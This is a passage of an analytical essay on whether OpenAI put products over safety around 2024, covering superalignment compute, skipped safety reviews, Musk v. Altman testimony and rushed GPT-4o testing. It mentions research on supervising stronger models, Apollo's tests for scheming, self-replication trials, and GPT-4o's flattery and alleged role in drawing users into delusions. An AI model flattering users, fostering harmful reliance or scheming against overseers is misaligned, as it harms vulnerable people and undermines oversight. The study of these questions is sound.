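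The lone source has some indirect support. AIwire reported a tweet in which Leike said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one. That group must already have had some chips, and nobody has described a jump in its allocation after the announcement. The superalignment team may have inherited the old allocation with the old staff, in which case the pledge changed very little besides outsiders' expectations.

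In December 2023, during its first months, the team published a paper on what it called weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers wanted to know what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the system it oversees, as people would be with a superintelligence. They could not test that directly, so they used a small model as the supervisor. It labelled examples, often wrongly, and they trained a much more capable model on the labels. The more capable model generally did better than the small one, although it could have learned to copy the small one's mistakes.

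Kahn describes this as success in getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, which overstates the result. The strong model did not recover everything it could do when trained on correct answers, and outperforming a bad teacher is not the same as being controlled by it. Still, this was a real result on the problem OpenAI had set the team, and the team had enough compute to get it, so the shortage was not total. The timing also loosely fits the majority's account, since a paper published in December rests mostly on experiments from before the crisis, when Sutskever was still there to argue for the team.

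### Why OpenAI said no

Leike's readers mostly assumed that the chips went to products, and the company had a motive to do this. Friar wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute", and gave annualised revenue of $2 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2024. Based on her figures for power, that is about $10 billion a year per gigawatt in both years. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 capacity, or 0.04 gigawatts, corresponds to $400 million of revenue a year.

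This is a crude average, since much of the capacity went to training and earned nothing directly. Friar also had an interest in presenting computing power as a source of future revenue, because OpenAI was raising huge sums to buy more. But she wrote that the company firmly believed more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. An executive who believed this in 2024 would have expected every chip given to Leike to cost OpenAI revenue.

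None of the accounts says whether product teams' requests were granted, or identifies a product that got the GPUs Leike's team had asked for, so this motive is unproven. The researchers' belief about profit-making work is some evidence, because they knew the company, but they were guessing at the reasons of people above them.

Every team at OpenAI may also have been short of computing power. Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and says that OpenAI depended on a single provider three years earlier. According to the New Yorker, the Wall Street Journal described Altman's plan in February 2024 for a chip venture that would need five to seven trillion dollars. Altman presumably wanted to raise that much because he thought he didn't have enough chips.

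Scarcity explains why somebody had to go without, but not why OpenAI so regularly refused this team, the one research group with a public promise of compute. The promise also concerned chips that OpenAI had already secured, so a later shortage of new ones is a poor excuse for breaking it. And if the whole company was short of chips, deciding who got them meant setting priorities, which is what Leike was complaining about.

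Sutskever's loss of influence explains the change over time better than scarcity does. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments about its allocation. Some reports said he co-led the team remotely after the crisis, but Kahn's sources said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. Leike had to argue for the team's allocation alone, and his relationship with Altman was uneasy. When Altman told an internal meeting that safety teams had been "looped in" on the chip venture, Leike sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that those teams had approved it.

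If this explanation is right, it is more damaging to OpenAI than it first appears. It would mean that the company didn't deliberately deny alignment research computing power for the sake of ChatGPT, but that a four-year public commitment depended on one man's standing in the company, and nobody else with power took it up when he lost that standing. The explanation also can't account for the first five months if the dissenting source is right about them.

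Murati reportedly replied to Leike that the commitment had never been realistic. On the most demanding reading of the pledge, her objection was reasonable in the summer of 2023, when keeping it would have taken a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. But by May 2024 capacity had grown to 2.6 times its July 2023 level, so the same amount of computing was under 8 percent of the total, and 5 percent of the July 2023 capacity was under 2 percent. Keeping the less demanding version of the pledge would have been quite feasible by then.

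An unrealistic promise is also a poor explanation for the refused flex requests. It would explain why a team promised 20 percent of the computing power got 8, but not why executives repeatedly refused more to a team that was getting 1 or 2 percent, unless its requests were enormous, and nobody has said they were.

The most likely explanation combines several of these: chips were scarce, the team had low priority from early on, and its priority fell further once Sutskever could no longer speak for it. That is enough to support Leike's sentence about struggling for compute. It doesn't establish that ChatGPT got the chips, since they could equally have gone to training larger models.

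OpenAI's leaders may also have thought less of the research than Leike's team did. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman favoured learning from real systems. According to Tech Brew, Altman later told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI ...". An executive with that outlook could refuse the team's request for GPUs without considering revenue, because he expected to learn more about safety from the next model than from the team's experiments. That is a respectable view of how to do the science, but it differs from the one OpenAI advertised in July 2023.

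## Safety reviews and internal warnings before May 2024

Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had given way to products "over the past years", a much longer period than the few months in which his team was struggling for chips. He joined OpenAI in early 2021, so he presumably meant the three years since then. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's safety reviews in those years concerns three disputed episodes. Several of the people involved have described them under oath in a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later started a competitor, xAI. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

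Complaints that OpenAI put business first began before Leike joined. According to a New Yorker passage quoted by thezvi, Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while the company was negotiating Microsoft's 2019 investment. The top item was the merge-and-assist promise in OpenAI's charter, which committed the company to stop competing with a safety-minded group that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. Altman agreed to it. Amodei then found a provision in the deal that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember this.

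Amodei left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, and his quarrel with Altman was partly about power. Sutskever later complained in writing that Altman took no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he didn't know Amodei's conditions precisely but thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. If Amodei's account is right, OpenAI put an investor's terms ahead of a safety commitment, but the episode doesn't concern how OpenAI tested its products.

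### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its own products, including the Bing search engine, so both companies had an interest in checking them. They created a joint review panel, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's procedures to 2021 and describes them as a comprehensive review before release, set up well before any law required one.

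The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, which were levels of ability at which the panel was to review a model before its first release. The panel was also to review "downstream deployment", which means putting a model into another product or service. Part of its job was capability discovery, or finding out what a model could do, since large models often have abilities that nobody deliberately gave them.

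Leike's charge is about this sort of process. It came early, applied to Microsoft as well as OpenAI, and was supposed to happen before the public got the model. Its value depended on both companies waiting for the panel and on OpenAI's executives reporting the panel's decisions accurately.

The reviews were fairly crude. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board until November 2023, said in a deposition played at the trial that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". According to live coverage by Lopatto (2026), she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Toner was one of the directors who fired Altman, so she had no reason to flatter the company, yet she described an improvement and Leike described a decline. They could both be right, since the safety board may have learned to do better reviews while the pressure to release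 products grew faster than its influence.

### Three enhancements and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the nonprofit board that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the panel had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from an excerpt of Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI.

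Altman was wrong about two of the three features, and both mistakes made OpenAI look further along than it was. They could still have been innocent. He might have heard that the panel was happy with a feature and reported it as approved before the formal decision, or he might have relied on a subordinate's summary.

The episode doesn't show that OpenAI released anything without a review. OpenAI did not launch GPT-4 until March 2023, which left some time to get the other two enhancements approved or to drop them. OpenAI has also said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before the launch, and Altman and Brockman were presumably thinking of this work when they answered Leike. Six months is a long time to hold back a finished model in a competitive business, and this delay is probably the best evidence against the claim that products always came first.

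The false statement did more harm to oversight than to testing. The nonprofit's directors were the only people who could overrule Altman, but they met a few times a year and depended on him for most of their information. A director who believes the safety panel has approved a feature has no reason to ask for a delay. Toner found the discrepancy by checking, but directors can't check everything they hear.

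### The test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India, through Bing, before the panel had cleared it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the New Yorker's investigation, dates the test to 2022. It says that users did not know what the model was, and that OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test. Windows Central had earlier relayed a similar account from the Wall Street Journal. A New Yorker passage quoted by thezvi calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, which is probably loose wording for GPT-4.

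On this account, Microsoft skipped the review, and OpenAI deserves some credit for objecting. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's own staff were cutting corners. But it shows that the panel could not stop one of its two members from going ahead, a serious defect in a body meant to control releases.

After the test, Altman briefed the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit for many hours without mentioning it. As one director, Tasha McCauley, was leaving the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the New Yorker that "it just was kind of completely ignored". The quoted passage doesn't make clear whether he meant the required review or the breach itself.

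Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had breached an agreement about safety, so the chief executive had reason to tell the board about the trial even though it was limited and did no obvious damage. The directors needed to hear about it from him rather than in a corridor, because they were the people best placed to raise it with Microsoft.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, discussed the test at the trial. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model did not present a huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her argument is that a company that skips low-stakes reviews won't be in the habit of waiting for them when the stakes are higher.

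The thresholds were meant to separate the models that needed a review from those that didn't, so that a company could save its effort for the former. By every account, this model needed a review. Microsoft could have argued for a higher threshold, but it went ahead without the panel's decision.

Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the panel had reviewed several advanced models, "including GPT-4". That may well be true of GPT-4's general release in March 2023, and it doesn't conflict with the reports about India.

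Thezvi thinks the test also did lasting damage by putting Sydney, the Bing chatbot's erratic persona, into the text that later models learned from. This seems doubtful, because Microsoft launched the chatbot much more widely in February 2023, and people wrote far more about Sydney then than they could have after a quiet trial in one country.

### The disputed review of GPT-4 Turbo

The third episode, in 2023, concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced that November. The main witness is Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, whose video deposition Musk's lawyers played to the jury. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. After talking to Altman, she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Asked in the deposition whether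 Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No", according to *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026).

Murati testified under threat of perjury, as Futurism's *Under Oath* points out, and was describing a conversation she had taken part in, so her account is better evidence than the reports about the GPT-4 enhancements. She now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her some interest in Altman looking bad. But she was not an ally of Leike's, as she was the executive who reportedly told him to stop pressing for the promised compute.

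Before the board fired Altman, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for its independent directors, with one section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Sutskever said in his deposition that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter, so the memo isn't independent confirmation of her account.

OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel. Sutskever said he didn't know, and that he didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He said he had thought at the time that he knew, but his knowledge was secondhand, and he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

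Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His view of a director's duties is reasonable, but he was assuming that Molo's account was true. Murati's testimony about what Altman told her doesn't establish that the model was released without a review.

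OpenAI might have had a respectable argument for skipping the review. GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of a model the panel had already examined, and a lawyer could reasonably have concluded that it crossed no new threshold. But Murati denied that the lawyers had reached that conclusion.

Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", not as a complaint about safety. She said she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her. The Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her concern that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". The management problem is hard to separate from safety in this case, because a safety panel can't work if the chief executive gives his staff a false account of when they need to consult it.

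Three months later, Leike made a similar complaint about the chip venture. Altman had said only that safety teams were "looped in", which does not mean they approved the plan, so he could say he had said nothing false. But Toner, Murati and Leike held different positions at OpenAI, and over about 15 months each objected to Altman's account of what someone else had approved or decided. Any one of these incidents could be a misunderstanding, but that explanation is less likely for all three. The New Yorker, however, reviewed Sutskever's and Amodei's documents and found no "smoking gun" in them.

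### From research to products

Campbell's testimony came closest to Leike's charge. She said that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there, Piedmont Exedra reported. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 had less experience with safety than their predecessors. By then she worked on a team preparing for AGI.

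Campbell's testimony supports only part of what Leike wrote. OpenAI had no product with a mass audience before ChatGPT, so it was bound to become more commercial after it launched one. A company can do that without neglecting safety, and could even use the revenue to pay for more safety research. Showing that OpenAI became more commercial at the expense of safety would also require evidence about reviews or budgets.

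On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked her about money and computing power. In one press account, she acknowledged that building AGI probably required significant funding, but added that building a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined. In another, she agreed that commercial AI products needed a great deal of computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". These answers are compatible if she thought the mission was to make AGI go well, whoever built it, although most of OpenAI's leaders thought they had to build it themselves.

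The lawyers also got Campbell, one of Musk's own witnesses, to say that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called this her "speculative opinion". This was a good point against Musk, who ran xAI while asking a court to punish OpenAI for straying from its mission. It does little to answer Leike, because he was comparing safety with products inside OpenAI, and OpenAI could be ahead of xAI on safety and still put products first.

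### What the directors said about trust

Tasha McCauley's testimony was mostly about whether the board could oversee the company. In her video deposition she said the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. She said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing that other people at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty. She was also unsure whether the nonprofit board still had meaningful control over the commercial arm, and she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

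Of these complaints, only McCauley's remark about copying concerns culture, which is the harder half of Leike's charge to test. The remark is also secondhand, since she was a part-time director describing what she had heard from employees, and the reported testimony doesn't identify any of them.

Toner had said much the same in public before the trial. In May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's thread, she said that Altman had for years kept information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at OpenAI, "in some cases outright lying" (Fortune, 2024). She said, for example, that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter.

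Sutskever testified in person on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) says that he spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board. His deposition suggests a less dramatic account, in which he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but wrote the memo because the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. Most or all of those came from Murati. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

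The memo connected honesty with safety. According to the New Yorker, Sutskever concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". But he admitted in his deposition that he had not checked several of the memo's stories, and that he knew of no director who had spoken to the witnesses he suggested. He called the process that led to Altman's firing "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

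Sutskever was also asked why he left OpenAI in May 2024, the same week as Leike. He said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and did not mention safety. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, which might have made him more careful, but he had still confirmed that the memo's harshest line was his view at the time.

OpenAI's main reply is that the board did not fire Altman over safety. In a statement that Fortune (2024) printed, the company cited an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, made the same argument in the Economist, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

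Toner agreed, telling the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the firing was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, Fortune (2023) reported. Neither her statement nor the review's finding meant that OpenAI's safety reviews were in good order. The directors lost trust in Altman partly because of statements about those reviews, so a finding that they fired him for dishonesty fits Leike's account at least as well as it fits OpenAI's.

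The review is hard to assess because OpenAI never released a written report. The New Yorker reported that many current and former employees were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed. Thezvi quotes evidence that the lawyers kept to a narrow set of questions and gave their findings orally, but this is not enough to support his claim that the investigation was mostly fake. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation's integrity.

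### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important research secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, about a month before Leike resigned.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said that he first shared the memo with colleagues and then, after a serious security incident, with a couple of board members. Management was unhappy about this, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. OpenAI later dismissed him, officially for a leak. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He said OpenAI also told him that the security memo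 was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Both sides agree that he raised the concerns, including with the board, but they disagree about why he lost his job. No public document settles the question. Sending an internal document to outsiders is a normal reason for dismissal at a company with secrets to protect, especially if critics say its security is poor. But he and OpenAI disagree about how sensitive the document was, and researchers routinely ask outsiders to comment on drafts.

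The formal warning is the more telling part of the story, if it happened as Aschenbrenner said. The nonprofit's directors were responsible for overseeing safety, and security was the first item on Leike's list of things OpenAI was neglecting. An employee who gets into trouble for taking a security problem to those directors will not do it again, and his colleagues will notice. However, Aschenbrenner is the only source for this account. He had a grievance, and by the time he told the story he was also promoting an investment fund built on his predictions about AGI.

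### What the jury could decide

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight in Musk's case against OpenAI as whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. Musk's narrower legal claim was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. Altman answered that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed.

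Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept most of the argument about safety from the nine jurors. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", she told the lawyers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. When Musk's side called an expert named Russell, she barred him from discussing catastrophe or extinction. Musk's lawyer, Molo, protested that the risk was real, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*. She replied that she was sure he believed that, and that it was ironic that his client was developing the same technology.

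A verdict for either side could therefore not settle Leike's charge, because nobody asked the jurors whether safety had taken a back seat to products. They could find that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose because of how it divided the money, without believing that it had skipped any safety review. They could also believe all of Murati's testimony and still find for OpenAI, because Musk had sued too late or had once favoured a for-profit company himself.

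## The safety testing of GPT-4o

Leike did not name GPT-4o in his thread, but it was the launch closest to it. OpenAI presented the model four days before he posted. The company had adopted its Preparedness Framework five months earlier, and GPT-4o comes first in its list of models whose test results it has published under that policy. The launch was therefore an early trial of the process that Altman and Brockman cited in their answer to Leike.

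### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dealt only with catastrophic risk, meaning anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. It covered four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, a model's ability to act on its own, for instance by copying or improving itself. Testers were to rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each category.

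They were to rate each model twice, before and after adding safeguards such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. For the first rating, they had to look for the worst case, using versions of the model trained for misuse. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower in every category, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

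The preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appointed, assessed the evidence and made recommendations. The chief executive or someone he designated then decided, and the board of directors could reverse the decision. The leaders could also decide without the advisory group, so the group could not hold up a decision.

OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed", including during training, but set no minimum number of days for testing. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay posted soon after the policy came out, called it better than expected but vague in several places, and warned that it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit. OpenAI seems to have seen the problem too, because it planned safety drills at least once a year that would cover "the pressures of our business or our culture".

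The framework lists Leike's superalignment team among the groups the preparedness team would consult, so he may have known a good deal about the GPT-4o tests, though there is no evidence that he took part in them.

### One week, or nine days

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* describes a July 2024 Washington Post report in which three people familiar with the matter said safety staff felt pressed to hurry the new catastrophic-risk tests. OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date, and the tests took about a week. "We basically failed at the process," one source said.

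OpenAI had also invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. This is the most quoted detail, but it matters less than the fixed date and is rather weak evidence, since a company can cancel a party.

A representative of the preparedness team also told the Post that the timing of the tests had been "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*. This statement carries more weight than the anonymous complaints because the preparedness team was responsible for the tests and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own haste. OpenAI replied that it had cut no corners and had held back some of the model's multimedia features, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

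In September the Wall Street Journal published a more detailed account of the launch. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, wrote that multiple sources had independently confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline. Safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. They pleaded with Mira Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams asked, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not move.

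According to the same article, OpenAI scheduled its event for that date largely to draw attention away from Google's developer conference, which was due to open the next day, 14 May.

The safety teams had not entirely finished or verified their tests by then, but their preliminary assessment was that GPT-4o was safe to launch. Later a safety researcher told colleagues that the model might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, which would have put it above OpenAI's limit for release.

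OpenAI disputed this account. It told Fortune that only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates, and that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process". It also said that the model's persuasion rating was medium, and that tests after the launch produced higher ratings because of a methodological flaw.

Most of the detail in the Fortune article comes from one person familiar with the rollout, who described the nine days, the long hours, the appeal to Murati and the persuasion finding. A second person called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards". Fortune does not specify which points its other sources confirmed. All of its sources were anonymous, and some may also have talked to the Post or the Journal, so readers can't assume the three reports are independent.

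### The ratings OpenAI published in August

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is OpenAI's main public evidence that the model met the company's standard. It is dated 8 August, 87 days after the launch and about four weeks after the Post's report. It rates the model medium overall, because the framework uses a model's highest rating in any category as its overall score.

| Category | What would earn a "high" rating | Some of GPT-4o's results | Rating |
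|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Developing working attacks on well-defended targets without human help | Solved 19 percent of high-school hacking challenges, none at college level and 1 percent at professional level, with ten attempts at each | Low |
| Biological threats | Helping an expert create a new threat, or someone with basic training create any | Scored 69 percent on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Low |
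| Persuasion | Being as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent" | Beat professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall | Medium, marginally |
| Model autonomy | Doing new, open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Failed all 100 trials of copying itself and acquiring resources, though it completed some of the steps | Low |

These ratings describe GPT-4o before safeguards, so it was within the limit even without them. In cybersecurity and autonomy it was far below a high rating, and a hurried test is less worrying when the margin is that wide. OpenAI also had reason to expect modest results, because GPT-4o only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code.

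The framework groups biological threats with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, but the card reports preparedness tests only for biological threats.

The card partly contradicts the claim by some of OpenAI's critics that the company did all of its safety testing in a week. Starting in early March, more than 100 outside testers, known as red teamers, tried to make various versions of GPT-4o misbehave. OpenAI also says that it ran the preparedness tests throughout training and development, with "a final sweep before model launch". The week reported by the Post and the nine days reported by Fortune may both refer to that final sweep.

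The early red teaming could not replace the final tests, because the first red teamers used unfinished versions of the model and focused mainly on speech. A model can change considerably in its last weeks of training, which is why final tests are needed.

The card also includes work from after 13 May. Red teaming continued until late June, and two independent research groups, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model after OpenAI had released the text version. The study of GPT-4o's voice surveyed people again a week after trying to change their opinions, so the whole study could hardly have fitted into nine days. This work is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI's leaders knew when they decided to launch.

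OpenAI kept testing the voice features, which counts in its favour. It had demonstrated a lifelike voice on 13 May but at first released the model with text output only. Holding back voice, the most eye-catching feature, gave the testers another six weeks or more to work on the part of the model that raised the newest risks, such as imitating a real person's voice.

### Whether OpenAI hurried the tests

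OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. The Post's sources, Fortune's sources and a representative of the preparedness team all described a rush, and OpenAI acknowledged the stress but denied that it had skipped anything. The exact length of the testing is less certain, but the reported figures of a week and nine days are close enough to be two people's memories of the same period.

The figure of 20 hours a day presumably describes the worst days, since nobody works that long for nine days running. Nine such days would total 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks. Long hours can make up for a short schedule in automated testing, but they help much less with experiments on human volunteers, checking surprising results, or adding a safeguard and testing the model again. Fortune's source said the teams had failed to finish the checking.

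Readers can reasonably discount the witnesses' accounts somewhat. Safety testers nearly always want more time, and some OpenAI employees told Fortune that colleagues who worried too much about safety were reluctant ever to release a product. But Murati had agreed to requests for more time before, so it was possible to persuade her.

Her refusal in May 2024 is evidence for Leike's broadest claim, although her earlier delays show that safety staff could sometimes get a launch postponed. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI kept to a date chosen to upstage Google while its safety staff were asking for more time. Five days after that launch, Altman and Brockman wrote that it was fine for safety work to delay a release.

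Kahn and colleagues heard similar complaints about o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that September. One source said that Altman wanted to release it almost as soon as training had finished, largely to impress investors in a funding round, and that the objections of many teams under Murati were overruled. OpenAI responded with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of the board's safety committee, that praised the "rigorous evaluations". Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, mentioned "a fierce conflict about compute" during o1's development, so Leike's team was not the only one competing for it.

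### Whether OpenAI broke a rule

There is no proof that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework when it launched GPT-4o. The framework set no minimum testing time, Altman had the authority to approve the launch, and the model's medium risk rating permitted it. OpenAI had promised independent audits of its test results but had left their timing to the Safety Advisory Group, its leaders and the board, so it could bring in METR and Apollo after the launch.

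The unfinished tests come closest to a breach of the policy. OpenAI had said it would release only models rated medium or below, which a reader would naturally take to mean a final rating. But OpenAI never wrote that the rating had to be final, and its safety team did have a preliminary one. The essay's warning that the policy depended on OpenAI following its spirit was about this sort of case.

The later persuasion finding is harder to judge. The framework gives a medium rating to a model about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, and a high rating to one that is far more persuasive than that. GPT-4o didn't outperform professional writers overall, so it seems unlikely to have reached the high level. OpenAI's explanation that the later tests were flawed is therefore plausible.

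OpenAI's account would be more convincing if the company had explained the flaw. According to the card, the text version "did not score higher than Medium", but OpenAI acknowledged to Fortune two months later that some tests after the rollout had given higher ratings. If OpenAI already had those results in August, it left them out of the card. The framework offered a fast track to the Safety Advisory Group for urgent changes in what the company knew about a model, but neither the card nor the Fortune article indicates whether anyone used it.

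Leike's charge could be true even if OpenAI followed its safety policy exactly, because the policy could have let the launch date determine how long the tests took.

### Whether GPT-4o was unsafe

The later evidence on the risks in the framework is mostly reassuring. METR gave GPT-4o 86 long tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and other areas, and found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. Apollo looked for the skills a model would need to scheme against its overseers, and concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

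OpenAI also argued to Fortune that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely since May. This is fair evidence that GPT-4o did not make catastrophic cyberattacks easy. It is weak evidence about persuasion, since people who have been talked into a false belief don't usually know it. A good outcome also can't justify the process, because OpenAI had to make its decision without knowing how things would turn out.

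The most serious accusations against GPT-4o since then concern the effect of long, intimate conversations on vulnerable people, a harm outside all four categories. OpenAI had noticed an early sign of this. Its system card reports that some testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together". The company called these cases apparently benign and said it would study emotional reliance further.

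More days for the preparedness tests would probably not have caught the danger, because those tests covered hacking, weapon-making, propaganda and software escaping human control. In 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. A broader or slower review might have caught the danger, but that is speculation.

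### The lawsuits

Several families and users have since cited the hurried testing in their claims against OpenAI. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued that August. As the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported, they alleged that Altman had brought the launch forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI had tested for a week instead of months.

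The family amended its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI "truncated safety testing" under competitive pressure, Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case* reported. In December, Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, accused OpenAI and Altman of an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025).

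Two more complaints followed in June 2026, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Both quote Leike's line about shiny products and allege that Altman "personally overruled" his safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week.

These are allegations, and they add little to what journalists had already published about the testing. The two complaints from 2026 rely on the remark about the launch party that the Post had printed two years earlier. They also blame Altman personally for overruling the safety team, whereas Fortune reported that Murati refused the extra time. Altman may well have given the order, since the Post's sources said that OpenAI's leaders set the date, but the press reports do not establish that he did.

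Both complaints also get the order of events wrong, because OpenAI launched GPT-4o four days before Leike gave his warning. They cite the warning and Altman's promise to do more, then claim that OpenAI broke the promise and rushed GPT-4o to market instead.

The Raine family has a more direct argument, about the rules for ChatGPT's behavior. TIME reported that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. Before the GPT-4o launch, the company changed them so that the model should not "change or quit the conversation" but also must not encourage self-harm. If a court finds that this change contributed to Adam's death, the fault will lie in a deliberate choice by OpenAI, which the company might not have reconsidered even with longer preparedness testing.

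It is unclear whether any court had ruled on the testing claims by October 2026. A trial could settle much of the dispute about May 2024, because the plaintiffs could demand the test schedule, the messages to Murati and the persuasion results that OpenAI has not published.

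## The teams meant to prepare OpenAI for AGI

Leike doubted that OpenAI was on course to be ready for AGI. The simplest way to check that forecast is to look at what happened to the people whose job was to prepare the company. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that had some version of that job. Nobody disputes the closures, but OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the work ended or continued under other managers.

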